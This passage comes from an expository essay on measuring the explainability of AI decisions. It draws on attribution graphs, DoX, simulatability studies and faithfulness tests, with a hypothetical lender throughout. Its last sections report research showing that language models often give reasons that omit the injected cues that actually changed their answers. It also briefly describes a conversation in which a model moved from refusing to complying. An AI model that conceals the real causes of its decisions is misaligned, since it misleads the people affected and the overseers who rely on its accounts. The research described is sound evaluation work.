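the activation of the source times the weight of the connection. Error nodes contribute to other nodes but have no incoming edges, because nothing in the graph accounts for them.

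Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. The default settings keep the nodes that carry about 80 percent of the influence on the output, then the edges that carry about 98 percent of the remaining influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so the researchers group similar ones by hand to make the diagram readable.

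The last step is to intervene on the original model by changing some features and checking whether the effects match the graph. In one example, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, completes "36+59=". In the graph, one path works out that the sum ends in 5, others estimate its size, and together they give 95. Carrying the one, as schoolchildren do, is a different method that gives the same answer. When the researchers reversed the activation of the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Reversing the features for the 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 that would match 6 + 6, so the researchers advise caution about the exact numbers.

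These interventions are a weaker test than they appear. Ameisen and colleagues keep attention fixed during them as well, and they acknowledge that a direct link in the graph is then almost bound to pass. The interventions therefore test whether the effects continue further along the path as the graph predicts. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. That is good evidence that the links are accurate on average, but a link in any one explanation could easily be wrong.

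### The completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues give each graph two scores that both depend on how much influence comes from error nodes. They take the absolute values of the edges and scale them so that each node's incoming edges sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of all paths from it to the output. If $N$ is the matrix of scaled edges, the matrix of these totals is $N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots$, with one term for each path length.

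Completeness is the share of nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens and not from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t i_t\,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t i_t}$$

Here $i_t$ is the influence of node $t$ on the output, with the output's own influence set to 1, and $e_t$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from error nodes. The sum covers every node that has inputs. Replacement is the share of end-to-end influence that starts at the prompt's tokens and passes only through features.

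Suppose a lender uses a language model that reads an applicant's file and writes "refuse", and the pruned graph contains only two features.

| Node | Where its input comes from | Share from errors | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output "refuse" | 0.7 from F, 0.2 from G, 0.1 from an error node | 0.1 | 1 |
| F, "grounds for refusal" | 0.8 from G, 0.2 from an error node | 0.2 | 0.7 |
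| G, "past default" | 0.75 from the token "default", 0.25 from an error node | 0.25 | 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.76 |

Completeness is (1 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.76 × 0.75) / 2.46, or about 0.83. Replacement is the total strength of the two routes from the token "default" to the output. The route through G alone has a strength of 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, and the route through G and then F has 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.42. Replacement is therefore 0.57, and the other 0.43 of the influence starts at an error node. Completeness is higher because it gives partial credit to each node, and each node here gets most of its input from known sources, whereas replacement is reduced by small errors that accumulate along a path.

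Ameisen and colleagues report values close to these for a real prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a simpler replacement, in which each feature contributes to only one layer, the same prompt scored 0.78 and 0.37. Because the model and the decision were the same, the drop from 0.61 to 0.37 is entirely due to the tool. So a low score for one graph is not evidence that the decision itself is hard to explain. Path length probably accounts for much of the gap. On a different prompt, the average path from token to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the simpler one, and each extra step adds error.

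Pruning lowers the scores too, because the researchers count what they remove as error. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, one of 55 had 0.70, and one of 27 had 0.58. Reports should therefore give the number of nodes with the score, for the same reason that they should give local mass with local loss. Otherwise anyone can improve the score by supplying a graph too large to read.

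Graph size is a greater problem for conversations, because an ordinary graph needs separate nodes for every token. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) average the model's internal activity over each turn of a conversation. They then learn features from the averages with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), another kind of network that breaks internal activity down into features. They estimate that a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens would need about 5,000 nodes instead of about 128,000. They compared these features with ordinary per-token ones and with a nested design in which half of the features must also reconstruct the turn averages. On 300 conversations with a 7-billion-parameter model, the nested features had the highest completeness and replacement scores, followed by the per-token features and then the turn-averaged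 ones.

In the one conversation the researchers examined closely, the lower-scoring graph was easier to read. Over 14 turns, the model went from refusing a request to complying with it and then to repeating itself. With turn-averaged features, the researchers could trace the repetition back to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. With per-token features, they arrived at "chemical compound names" and "JSON", a data format. They picked this conversation by hand, so it shows that the lower-scoring graph can be clearer, but not how often.

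Der and colleagues also found, without knowing why, that both scores rise as conversations get longer. Until the cause is known, it would be unwise to conclude from a higher graph score that a decision with a long history is more explainable than one with a short history.

### What a high score can leave out

Both scores take the attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)". This is accurate but doesn't explain how the model picked out 1945, because that happened in the attention patterns. The scores don't reflect this gap, because error nodes don't capture what is missing from the attention patterns. The researchers say this limitation makes their graphs essentially useless in many cases.

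The graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity helps explain the output. Haiku has features that lead it to say it cannot answer, and features for names it recognises suppress them. When the model invents facts about someone, it does so partly because the "can't answer" features were off. The researchers found the suppression by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

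Error nodes at least make some failures visible. In one test, the model refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, to write malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. A low score on such a graph is useful because it shows that readers shouldn't rely on the explanation.

The scores also do not depend on what the features mean. If someone swapped the labels "past default" and "grounds for refusal" in the lender's graph, it would still score 0.83 and 0.57. Mislabelling is a real risk. Ameisen and colleagues first thought that a feature for "6 + 9" detected any sum ending in 5, even though an arithmetic feature can be checked against every two-digit sum. Features for kinds of refusal would be much harder to check.

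*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping and labelling that researchers had done by hand. It groups units that respond to the same parts of the prompt and push the output in the same direction. One language model then describes each group, and another tries to predict the group's behaviour from the description alone. On questions about state capitals, descriptions of what activates a group had an average correlation of 0.77 with its actual behaviour when a model wrote them and 0.78 when people did. For descriptions of a group's effect on the output, the averages were 0.81 for models and 0.65 for people. These averages cover only eight groups from a circuit that researchers already understood well, but the method does score the labels themselves. *ADAG* also traces the model's own neurons, which avoids the errors of a trained replacement model, though it still holds attention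 fixed.

Another problem is that the graph describes the replacement, which may work differently from the model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both and compared the effects one layer later, the directions of the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The discrepancies grew considerably from layer to layer. Larger transcoders had higher completeness and replacement scores but were, if anything, slightly less faithful on this comparison.

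The cross-layer transcoder shortens paths, but it can also hide real steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the simpler replacement showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, while the cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into features at the first layer. If the original model really contains the chain, the cross-layer transcoder's graph is less faithful to it.

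### Computation density

A different approach is to leave the model's own operations in place and find out how few of them are enough to reproduce one output. This resembles the smallest sufficient reason, but with internal operations instead of facts about the applicant. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, treat each operation that passes information between two points in the model as an edge. They start at the final output and work backwards, repeatedly adding the available edge that makes the largest relative contribution to the point it feeds, until they reach a chosen number of edges. Then they set all other edges to zero and compare the reduced model's probabilities $\hat P_s$ with the full model's $P$:

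$$\delta(s) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v} \big|P(v) - \hat P_s(v)\big|$$

The sum covers all possible next tokens. If the full model gives "refuse" 0.7 and "approve" 0.3, and the reduced one gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the error is 0.2 even though "refuse" is the more likely token in both. The researchers repeat this at 26 sizes and plot error against size. The area under the curve is the computation density for that input. A larger area means the model needs more of its operations to produce that output.

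They applied the method to ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using sentences from Wikipedia. About 0.1 percent of the edges was enough to recover the most likely token, and about 1 percent recovered 40 to 60 percent of the probability. Getting much beyond 60 percent took roughly ten times as many edges. A model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer has about 5 million edges for a 100-token input, so 0.1 percent is still some 5,000 unlabeled operations.

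Density varies from one decision to another, as an explainability score should, and models partly agree on which inputs need more computation, with an average correlation of 0.52 between pairs of models. Density tended to be higher when the model was less certain of its answer, though the correlation was weak (0.22 on average), and it was consistently lower when the predicted word was common. Two decisions could therefore differ in density partly because one answer uses a rarer word, which has nothing to do with how well anyone can explain them.

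Kervadec and colleagues say that their search gives only an upper limit on the size of the smallest adequate subgraph, because a better search might find a smaller one. A high density may therefore mean only that the search missed a compact account of the output. A low density shows that a compact account exists, at least when edges are removed by setting them to zero, which can put the model into states that it never reaches in normal use.

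### Backup routes and the GPT-2 test

A subgraph can reproduce the output while leaving out part of the computation that produced it. Suppose a lender's program checks income and credit separately and refuses any applicant who fails either check. If an applicant fails both, a subgraph containing only the income check would reproduce the refusal, even though the credit check also ran and failing it would have been enough for a refusal.

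Wang and colleagues encountered this problem in GPT-2. They measured performance as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", which averaged 3.56. Their circuit alone came within 0.46 of that average. But when they disabled the heads that copy the right name to the output, performance fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over.

To look for such gaps, they proposed a test that they also call completeness, though it is unrelated to the score for attribution graphs. Disable the same set of components $K$ in both the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$, and compare their performance $F$:

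$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

If the circuit contains everything that matters, the difference should be small for every choice of $K$. There are too many choices to test them all, so the researchers tested a sample. When they picked sets at random, or disabled one whole class of heads at a time, the differences were small and the circuit seemed complete. They then ran a greedy search, which built up $K$ one component at a time to make the difference as large as possible, and found differences of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original effect. A deliberately cruder circuit did about as badly under the same search, although the two circuits had been easy to tell apart in the random tests.

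The random tests were poor evidence of completeness because a backup route shows up only when someone disables the right combination of components. The newer completeness and replacement scores are computed without disabling any components, so a high score on either does not rule out a backup route.

Researchers have made progress on finding such routes. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) traces most incompleteness to OR gates, where any one of several inputs is enough. The usual test starts from the original input and disrupts one component at a time. At the lender with two separate checks, the man is still refused when either check is disrupted, so both seem irrelevant. The opposite test starts from an altered input, such as an applicant whom the lender approves, and restores one component at a time. Restoring either failed check brings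 back the refusal, so this test finds both. But it misses AND gates, where several inputs are all needed. The credit check fails only if there is a past default and no collateral, so restoring just one of these changes nothing.

Chen and colleagues therefore run both tests. Connections that only the disrupting test finds belong to AND gates, those that only the restoring test finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find make additive contributions. Running both takes little more computation than existing methods and avoids a search through every combination, which quickly becomes infeasible. The two tests must be equally sensitive, because if one is stricter, some additive contributions will look like AND or OR gates.

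## The view that the recipient's understanding is the test

A refused applicant could do little with an attribution graph of several hundred nodes, even if every link in it were accurate. Some researchers conclude that explaining is something one person does for another, and that it succeeds only if the recipient understands more afterwards. Islam and colleagues define the explainability of a prediction as the extent of "transferable qualitative understanding" of how the input relates to the prediction, in a form that suits the recipient.

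People who favour other tests already rely on this one. Counterfactuals are meant to be useful to an applicant, and researchers prune attribution graphs so that people can read them. The main reason not to count a complete copy of a system as an explanation is that nobody would learn anything from it. Researchers can also observe the effects of understanding. Someone who understands a lender's refusal can answer questions about it and predict what the lender would do if the facts were different. Researchers have built scores on both abilities.

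### Explaining as answering questions

Sovrano and Vitali (2023), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, propose a score called the Degree of Explainability, or DoX. They take their definition of explanation from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who held that explaining is an illocutionary act, an act defined by the speaker's intention, as a promise is. Someone explains by answering a question with the intention of making the listener understand. A correct statement about how an electron emits a photon becomes an explanation only when a speaker offers it to make a particular person understand, with regard for what that person already knows. Until then it is explainable information, and DoX measures how much of this a text contains.

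Software cannot measure an intention, so Sovrano and Vitali look for something it can measure. If someone asks "How are you doing?", the reply "I am good" answers the question without explaining anything. Adding "because a journal accepted my paper" makes the reply an explanation, which they attribute to its also answering the question "why?". They infer that a text explains to the extent that it answers many generic questions about its subject, which they call archetypal questions and which include why, how, what, who, when, what if and what for. This makes the theory computable, but it leaves out the listener, since a text gets the same DoX whoever reads it.

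The calculation begins with a list of aspects, the topics that the explanation ought to cover, which someone has to choose for each case. The software splits the text into clauses and notes which aspects each clause mentions. It combines every archetype with every aspect to form questions such as "why the refusal?". A language model then turns each question and each clause into a list of numbers, and the similarity of the two lists serves as the clause's pertinence to the question, between 0 and 1. The software discards clauses below a threshold, as well as clauses that nearly duplicate a more pertinent one, and adds up the rest:

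$$P_{a,q} = \sum_{d \in D_a,\; p(d,q_a) \ge t} p(d, q_a), \qquad \text{average DoX} = \frac{1}{|Q|\,|A|}\sum_{q \in Q}\sum_{a \in A} P_{a,q}$$

Here $A$ is the set of aspects, $Q$ is the set of archetypes, and $D_a$ contains the clauses about aspect $a$. The question $q_a$ applies archetype $q$ to that aspect, $p$ is the pertinence, and $t$ is the threshold. All aspects and archetypes count equally. Sovrano and Vitali acknowledge evidence that people who ask about AI care most about "why" questions, but they prefer equal weights to a subjective ranking.

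### Two letters to the refused applicant

Suppose the lender writes to the applicant who has sufficient income, a past default and no collateral. A vague letter might read, "We refused your application because it did not meet our lending policy." A specific letter might read, "We refused your application because you have a past default and no collateral. With a clean record or collateral, you would have got the loan." This example uses four aspects (the decision, income, the credit record and collateral), the archetypes "why" and "what if", and a threshold of 0.5. The pertinence scores are invented, and each sentence gets the same score for every aspect it covers.

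| Sentence | Aspects covered | Why | What if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague letter | decision | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Specific letter, reasons | decision, credit record, collateral | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Specific letter, changes | decision, credit record, collateral | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The vague letter has only one score above the threshold, a 0.6 for "why" on one of the four aspects. It averages 0.15 for "why" and 0 for "what if", so its DoX is 0.075. The specific letter scores 0.8 for "why" and 0.9 for "what if" on three aspects each, so its averages are 0.6 and 0.675 and its DoX is about 0.64. The ranking is sensible, since the specific letter gives her something to dispute or change.

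If the specific letter said "a low income" instead of "a past default", and "a higher income" instead of "a clean record", it would cover income instead of the credit record, and with the same pertinence scores its DoX would again be 0.64. But the letter would be false, since her income was sufficient. Sovrano and Vitali state this limit. They assume that the information is correct, treat truth and explainability as separate properties, and advise using DoX together with a measure of correctness. An unfaithful explanation can therefore have a high DoX, and detecting it depends entirely on the accompanying measure.

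Another problem is that DoX adds up clauses, so the lender could raise it by enclosing a brochure about credit records. A decision has no highest possible DoX until someone limits the length of the letter.

### The evidence for DoX

Sovrano and Vitali tested the score on two systems. One uses a neural network to decide loan applications and lists the factors that would have to change for a different result. The other estimates a patient's risk of heart disease and uses SHAP to show how much each measurement contributed. Removing the explanation from each system's screen lowered the average DoX from 0.83 to 0.22 for loans and from 0.79 to 0.34 for heart disease. With a different language model scoring pertinence, the average fell from 0.63 to 0.19 and from 0.61 to 0.24. Some drop was almost inevitable, because the researchers had chosen aspects that the explanations covered, such as the relative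 importance of the factors.

They also drew on two studies with people. In the finance study, 103 people recruited online took a seven-question quiz about the loan system. Fifty-one saw only the system's ordinary explanation, while the other 52 could also click through to material from 58 web pages. The group with the extra material did better on the five questions that the ordinary explanation did not answer (U = 849.5, p = 0.007). In the healthcare study, 89 university students each used one of four versions of the heart disease system, three of which drew on 103 web pages. Students using any of these three scored higher than those given only the ordinary explanation on the 15 quiz questions that it did not answer, and those using the best version did so by a wide margin (U = 40, p = 0.0002).

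The paper gives these test statistics but no standard effect sizes. Together with the group sizes, the statistics imply that in finance, a person with the extra material would outscore a person without it in roughly two out of three comparisons. For the best healthcare version, with about 20 people per group, the figure is nearly nine in ten.

DoX rose along with the quiz scores, from 0.5 to 7.45 in finance and from 0.17 to 8.65 in healthcare. But the comparison covers only questions whose answers one group had and the other lacked, so it mainly confirms that people do better on a quiz when they can look up the answers. Many of the questions, such as what LDL cholesterol is, have nothing to do with why the system reached a particular decision. A more demanding test is whether DoX predicts quiz scores across the different versions. The correlation was 0.62 with a p-value of 0.38, which together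 imply only about four data points.

In the healthcare study, the three versions with extra material had the same DoX, even though one was a static document of more than 50 printed pages and another let people type in their own questions. Sovrano and Vitali accept that the score does not replace user studies and recommend it as an early check. A low DoX is a good reason to suspect that a text lacks the answers people need, but a high score is poor evidence that anybody understood the decision.

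### Predicting what the system will do

Researchers test simulatability by asking the recipient to predict the system's outputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, she uses explanations to predict the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, she sees an input, its output and the explanation, then predicts the output for a changed input. The usual score is the share of correct predictions.

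That share is hard to interpret without a baseline. The lender refuses five of the eight kinds of applicant, so someone who has learned nothing and always predicts refusal will be right 5/8 of the time. The next table adds two readers. One reads the correct general statement that income matters most and predicts approval for everyone with sufficient income. In the refused applicant's own case, she assumes the income fell short. The other reads the specific letter and assumes a clean record or collateral is always enough.

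| What the reader knows | Correct predictions for all eight kinds of applicant | Correct predictions for three single changes to the refused application |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so always predicts refusal | 5/8 | 1/3 |
| Income matters most | 7/8 | 1/3 |
| The specific letter | 5/8 | 3/3 |

In forward simulation across all applicants, the statement about income scores higher than the faithful letter, even though it misled the applicant about her own refusal. People who read the letter predict no better than people given no explanation, because it doesn't mention that applicants with low incomes always fail. When they predict the effect of changes to her own application, the letter leads them to the right answer every time, while the statement about income doesn't help. Forward simulation over all inputs measures how well people understand the system, so a score for a single decision should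 use counterfactual simulation, with changes close to that decision.

Simulatability also improves on DoX because a false explanation will usually lead to wrong predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the test to explanations that language models write about themselves. It reports the argument that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness, with a person or a language model making the predictions. But simulatability covers only the faithfulness that shows in outputs, so it cannot distinguish the two lenders that check income and credit in different orders.

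### Choosing a baseline and a way to mark the answers

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured how well each person could predict a model's output before seeing any explanations. In the forward test, people studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, people predicted how changes to an input would affect the model's output, before and after reading an explanation of the original prediction. The researchers collected 1,103 forward and 1,063 counterfactual responses. They also took steps to prevent people from succeeding by guessing the true label, since a person who recognises a positive film review could predict an accurate classifier's output without knowing how it works.

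Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations. But people who study the same examples twice may improve with practice alone, so it helps to add a separate group that never sees explanations. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) included such a group in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*. They randomly assigned 86 people to no explanations or to one of seven combinations of three kinds of chart, and asked them to predict a program's next move four times in a board game with 36 squares. The numbers of people who predicted each move exactly were 10, 3, 3 and 80. Three of the questions were so hard and the other so easy that no explanation could make a detectable difference, and the researchers found none.

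They therefore gave partial credit based on the program's own evaluation of each move. If $\hat a$ is the move it made, $a$ is the predicted move and $V$ is the value it assigned to each, the error is

$$V(\hat a) - V(a)$$

With partial credit, someone who predicts the program's second choice loses much less than someone who predicts its thirteenth. When the researchers graded predictions by the program's ranking, two of the hard questions became easy, because most people had chosen moves the program also rated highly. The difference between groups was statistically significant only on the first question. The grading method can evidently determine whether an explanation appears to help. Partial credit also requires the system's scores for the options it rejected, which an outsider who sees only its decisions does not have.

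### What people learned from rules and weights

In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested 340 people on a neural network that classified either wines or mushrooms from six attributes. Some people learned from a decision tree, some from a list of weights for the attributes, and some from a mixture. The explanations covered the whole model, not single decisions, and agreed with the network in 90 percent of the test cases. Each person predicted the network's output 40 times, then tried 40 times to reverse an output by changing one attribute. People could see the explanation in some trials but not in others.

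When people could see the decision tree, their forward predictions were correct 78.7 percent of the time for mushrooms and 74.8 percent for wine. When it was hidden, accuracy was 63.9 percent for both, compared with 50 percent for guessing. People given weights did about equally well whether or not they could see them, which suggests that weights are easier to remember. People also succeeded more often at reversing the wine classifications with weights (43.6 percent) than with the tree (26.8 percent). The tree was better for forward predictions about mushrooms when the explanation was visible, with 78.7 percent accuracy against 65.6 percent for weights.

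These results make it unlikely that one format is best for every task, and Rawshan and colleagues report that earlier comparisons of rules and weights also conflict. They are weaker evidence about the value of explanations in general, because every participant saw explanations at some point, so the trials with hidden explanations are not a true baseline. The researchers also excluded 300 people who failed a comprehension check, nearly as many as they kept, although the people who can't follow an explanation may be the ones who matter most to a lender.

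The low success rates for reversals are a concern for anyone scoring single decisions, because applicants usually want to reverse a refusal. Even with weights, people failed in more than half of their attempts on wine. If an explanation states the required change, as the specific letter does, the recipient doesn't have to work it out.

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use substitutes for human participants. Rawshan and colleagues built a model of human memory and reasoning. Its accuracy across 12 forward conditions correlated at 0.91 with that of their participants, but they had fitted the model to the same people's answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one artificial predictor with explanations and another without them as the necessary baseline. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that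 language models standing in for people can work out the answer without using the explanation.

### Prediction and over-reliance

An employee who uses a system's advice has to decide when to follow it, as well as predict it. Over-reliance means accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Good simulatability does not prevent either error. A loan officer might correctly predict that the system will refuse every applicant from a certain district, and still accept those refusals without asking whether they are justified.

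Experiments have found different effects of explanations on reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier work in which text arguing for the system's answer increased over-reliance, because people believed plausible arguments without checking their accuracy or logic. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that complex explanations, or ones that leave the uncertainty unclear, sometimes mislead people when the system is wrong, but that in one experiment causal explanations helped people notice that the system was unreliable. It also reports that incorrect pictures and text can be especially misleading when they support each other, and that people are more likely to question the system when the two conflict. *From Text to Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which highlighting only the parts of an explanation that matched the user's own reasoning reduced over-reliance.

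These results may mean that explanations help when they let people notice errors and harm when they only add arguments for the answer. To test this, researchers have to report separately how often people accept correct and incorrect outputs, because an explanation that makes people accept everything will raise their accuracy if the system is usually right. They also need to compare people using the system with the system alone. *AI Knows Best?* notes that people with AI help often do better than people without it, but no better than the AI alone.

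### What satisfaction questionnaires measure

Many studies ask people what they think of an explanation. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand the system. This work led to the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, and *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) uses a version with eight statements that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements cover, among other things, whether the explanations contain enough detail, appear complete, and let the reader judge when to trust the model. None of the eight tests whether the reader has understood correctly, so a reader of the false letter about income could sincerely give it top marks.

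In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared satisfaction with performance. They asked 189 people to choose the best ages to claim American Social Security benefits in a series of invented cases. During practice, one third got no explanations, one third got useful ones, and one third got "placebic" ones, which sound like explanations but add no information. When the best age was 70, for instance, the useful explanation was that a person with a long life expectancy gains from higher monthly payments, and the placebic one was that filing at 70 produces the most benefits. Everyone then took a test without help.

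The average error was 2.52 years after useful explanations, 2.87 after none and 3.05 after placebic ones. The difference between useful and placebic explanations was statistically significant, though group membership accounted for only 6 percent of the variation in errors. People given useful explanations earned clearly larger bonuses for accuracy than people given none, but their errors were not clearly smaller (p = 0.07). People were equally satisfied with the AI agent after useful and placebic explanations, to within half a point on a seven-point scale, and their satisfaction had almost no correlation with their errors.

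This is good evidence that people can be equally content with explanations of very different value, but the satisfaction score was rough. It averaged people's ratings of three statements, two of which were about whether they had enjoyed the agent or the collaboration. People also rated a separate set of statements about whether the explanations had helped, and the comparison of those ratings was inconclusive. People who made fewer errors gave higher ratings on this second set, so those ratings may partly reflect how well people thought they had done.

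Shymanski and colleagues also summarise other studies with similar findings. Eiband and colleagues found that placebic explanations raised trust in a recommendation system as much as real ones did. Chromik and colleagues found that people rated their own understanding lower after being tested on it. Satisfaction scales are therefore best treated as measures of plausibility. A low rating is still informative, because people may be unable to use a letter they find confusing, even if it is faithful. But a system that withheld decisions only when people disliked the explanations would let through well-written false explanations.

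### Whether a score for an audience is subjective

A score can depend on the recipient without being a matter of opinion. The same letter may be clear to a loan officer and baffling to a first-time borrower. Critics can object that this makes the score subjective, but other people can still check it. Suppose a lender claims that 80 percent of first-time borrowers who read the specific letter correctly predict the effect of three changes to the application, compared with 35 percent of those who read the vague one. Another team could repeat the test and find that the claim is false. Loan officers might score 95 percent on the same test, but that would not contradict the lender's claim, which is only about first-time borrowers.

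Automated scores also depend on such choices. Someone has to select the aspects and the threshold for DoX, and changing only the language model moved the loan system's explanation score from 0.83 to 0.63. Sovrano and Vitali call the metric objective because it does not depend on people's opinions. By that standard, a prediction test with a stated audience and task is also objective.

The reply works only if the lender fixes the audience and the task before testing and chooses them to match the people who will receive the letters. Otherwise the lender could recruit experts or ask only about changes with obvious effects. Even then, a reliable score can't show whether one particular applicant understands her refusal. She can make only a few predictions about her own case, so one lucky guess would change her result considerably. A reliable percentage requires many readers like her, and it measures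 how well such people understand the refusal.

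## The view that a language model can report its own reasons

A lender that uses a language model to decide applications can also use it to explain the decisions. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and anyone can ask a model afterwards why it answered as it did. Either kind of explanation adds little to the cost of the decision and uses words the applicant already knows. The applicant can also ask follow-up questions, such as whether collateral would have helped. Neither method requires access to the model's weights, so both work even for commercial models whose weights are secret.

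Defenders of the view can add that a model produces its answer from both the question and the chain of thought it has already written. The chain of thought can therefore be part of what led to the refusal, unlike an explanation written afterwards. A model may also have information about its own processing that an outsider lacks, and there is now some experimental evidence that it does.

A model trained to write convincing text can give a convincing reason for a decision whether or not that reason affected it. A score for the model's explanation therefore has to measure faithfulness, which researchers mainly test in three ways.

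### Omitted causes, false causes and missing detail

Suppose the lender's model normally follows the rule I and (D or C). A new applicant has sufficient income, a clean record and no collateral, so she should get the loan. But a senior loan officer has added a line to her file advising refusal, and the model refuses her. It would have approved her without that line, or even with it if she had had collateral.

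An account that gives only the applicant's lack of collateral is true but omits a cause. She never learns about the officer's advice, which she might have disputed. An account that gives low income as the reason is false, and may lead her to spend months trying to earn more. A third account might give both the officer's advice and the lack of collateral, but not how the model weighed them. It leaves out only detail, as any explanation short enough to read must. To tell an omitted cause from missing detail, one can ask whether the decision would have been different without the missing item.

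### Three tests on forty refusals

An examiner can create such cases. Suppose she takes 100 applications with sufficient income, a clean record and no collateral, all of which the model approves, and adds the officer's line to each. The model now refuses 40. For a cue-mention test, she counts how many of its accounts of those 40 refusals mention the officer's advice. She leaves out the other 60 applications because the cue did not change the decision.

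She can also test counterfactual simulatability by having a reader predict the model's answers to altered applications. For each refusal, she separately tries removing the officer's line, adding collateral, and raising the income. The model approves the application after either of the first two changes but still refuses it when only the income is raised. A reader without an account expects every refusal to stand and is right about one of the three, while a reader with an account expects approval only when the alteration removes the stated reason.

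In a reasoning-edit test, she deletes the reasoning, makes the model answer without it, and counts the refusals that turn into approvals. With invented counts, the results might look like this:

| Reason in the account | Refusals | Accounts that mention the cue | Correct predictions per refusal | Refusals reversed by deleting the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's advice | 26 | 26 | 2 of 3 | 6 |
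| No collateral | 10 | 0 | 2 of 3 | 5 |
| Low income | 4 | 0 | 0 of 3 | 3 |
| All | 40 | 26 (65%) | 72 of 120 in total (60%) | 14 (35%) |

To compare predictions with the baseline, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement in accuracy by the largest improvement that was possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

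A gain of 1 means the accounts allow perfect prediction, 0 means they don't help, and a negative gain means they make predictions worse. Here accuracy rises from 1/3 to 0.6, so the gain is 0.4. For a single refusal, the gain is 0.5 if the account gives the officer's advice or the lack of collateral as the reason, and −0.5 if it gives low income.

The cue-mention test gives good evidence that a particular account omitted a cause, because the examiner knows that adding the line changed the answer. If the model's answers vary, she should run both versions several times. But the test gives the ten omissions and the four false accounts the same score, and a mention of the officer does not show that the rest of an account is true. For an ordinary refusal, where nobody inserted a cue, the 65 percent only describes how the model did on earlier tests.

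The prediction test works on ordinary refusals too, and it separates the false accounts from the others. It doesn't separate the ten omissions from the accounts that mention the officer, because each kind reveals one way to reverse the refusal and misses the other. The result also depends on which alterations are chosen, and three alterations are too few to score one decision reliably.

If deleting the reasoning reverses a refusal, the reasoning contributed to that refusal. If the refusal stands, the reasoning may have been irrelevant, or the model may have a backup route, like the one researchers found in GPT-2. Accounts that mention the officer do worst on this test because his line remains in the file and is usually enough for a refusal. The false accounts do best. In three of the four cases, the reasoning helped to produce the refusal even though the applicant's income was sufficient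 and raising it would have changed nothing. Reasoning can therefore affect a decision and still give a false reason for it.

### How often models mention a cue

Tests of whether models' chains of thought mention the biasing cues that changed their answers go back to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues found that they rarely did. In a 2025 test by Yanda Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such cues 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

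*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a cue and then with cues pointing to a wrong answer. The cues included the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor, the model's own supposed earlier answer, and an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. With the five cues that consisted of added text, models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases. A language model used as a judge classified 69.7 percent of the chains of thought as acknowledging the cue. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge cues more often.

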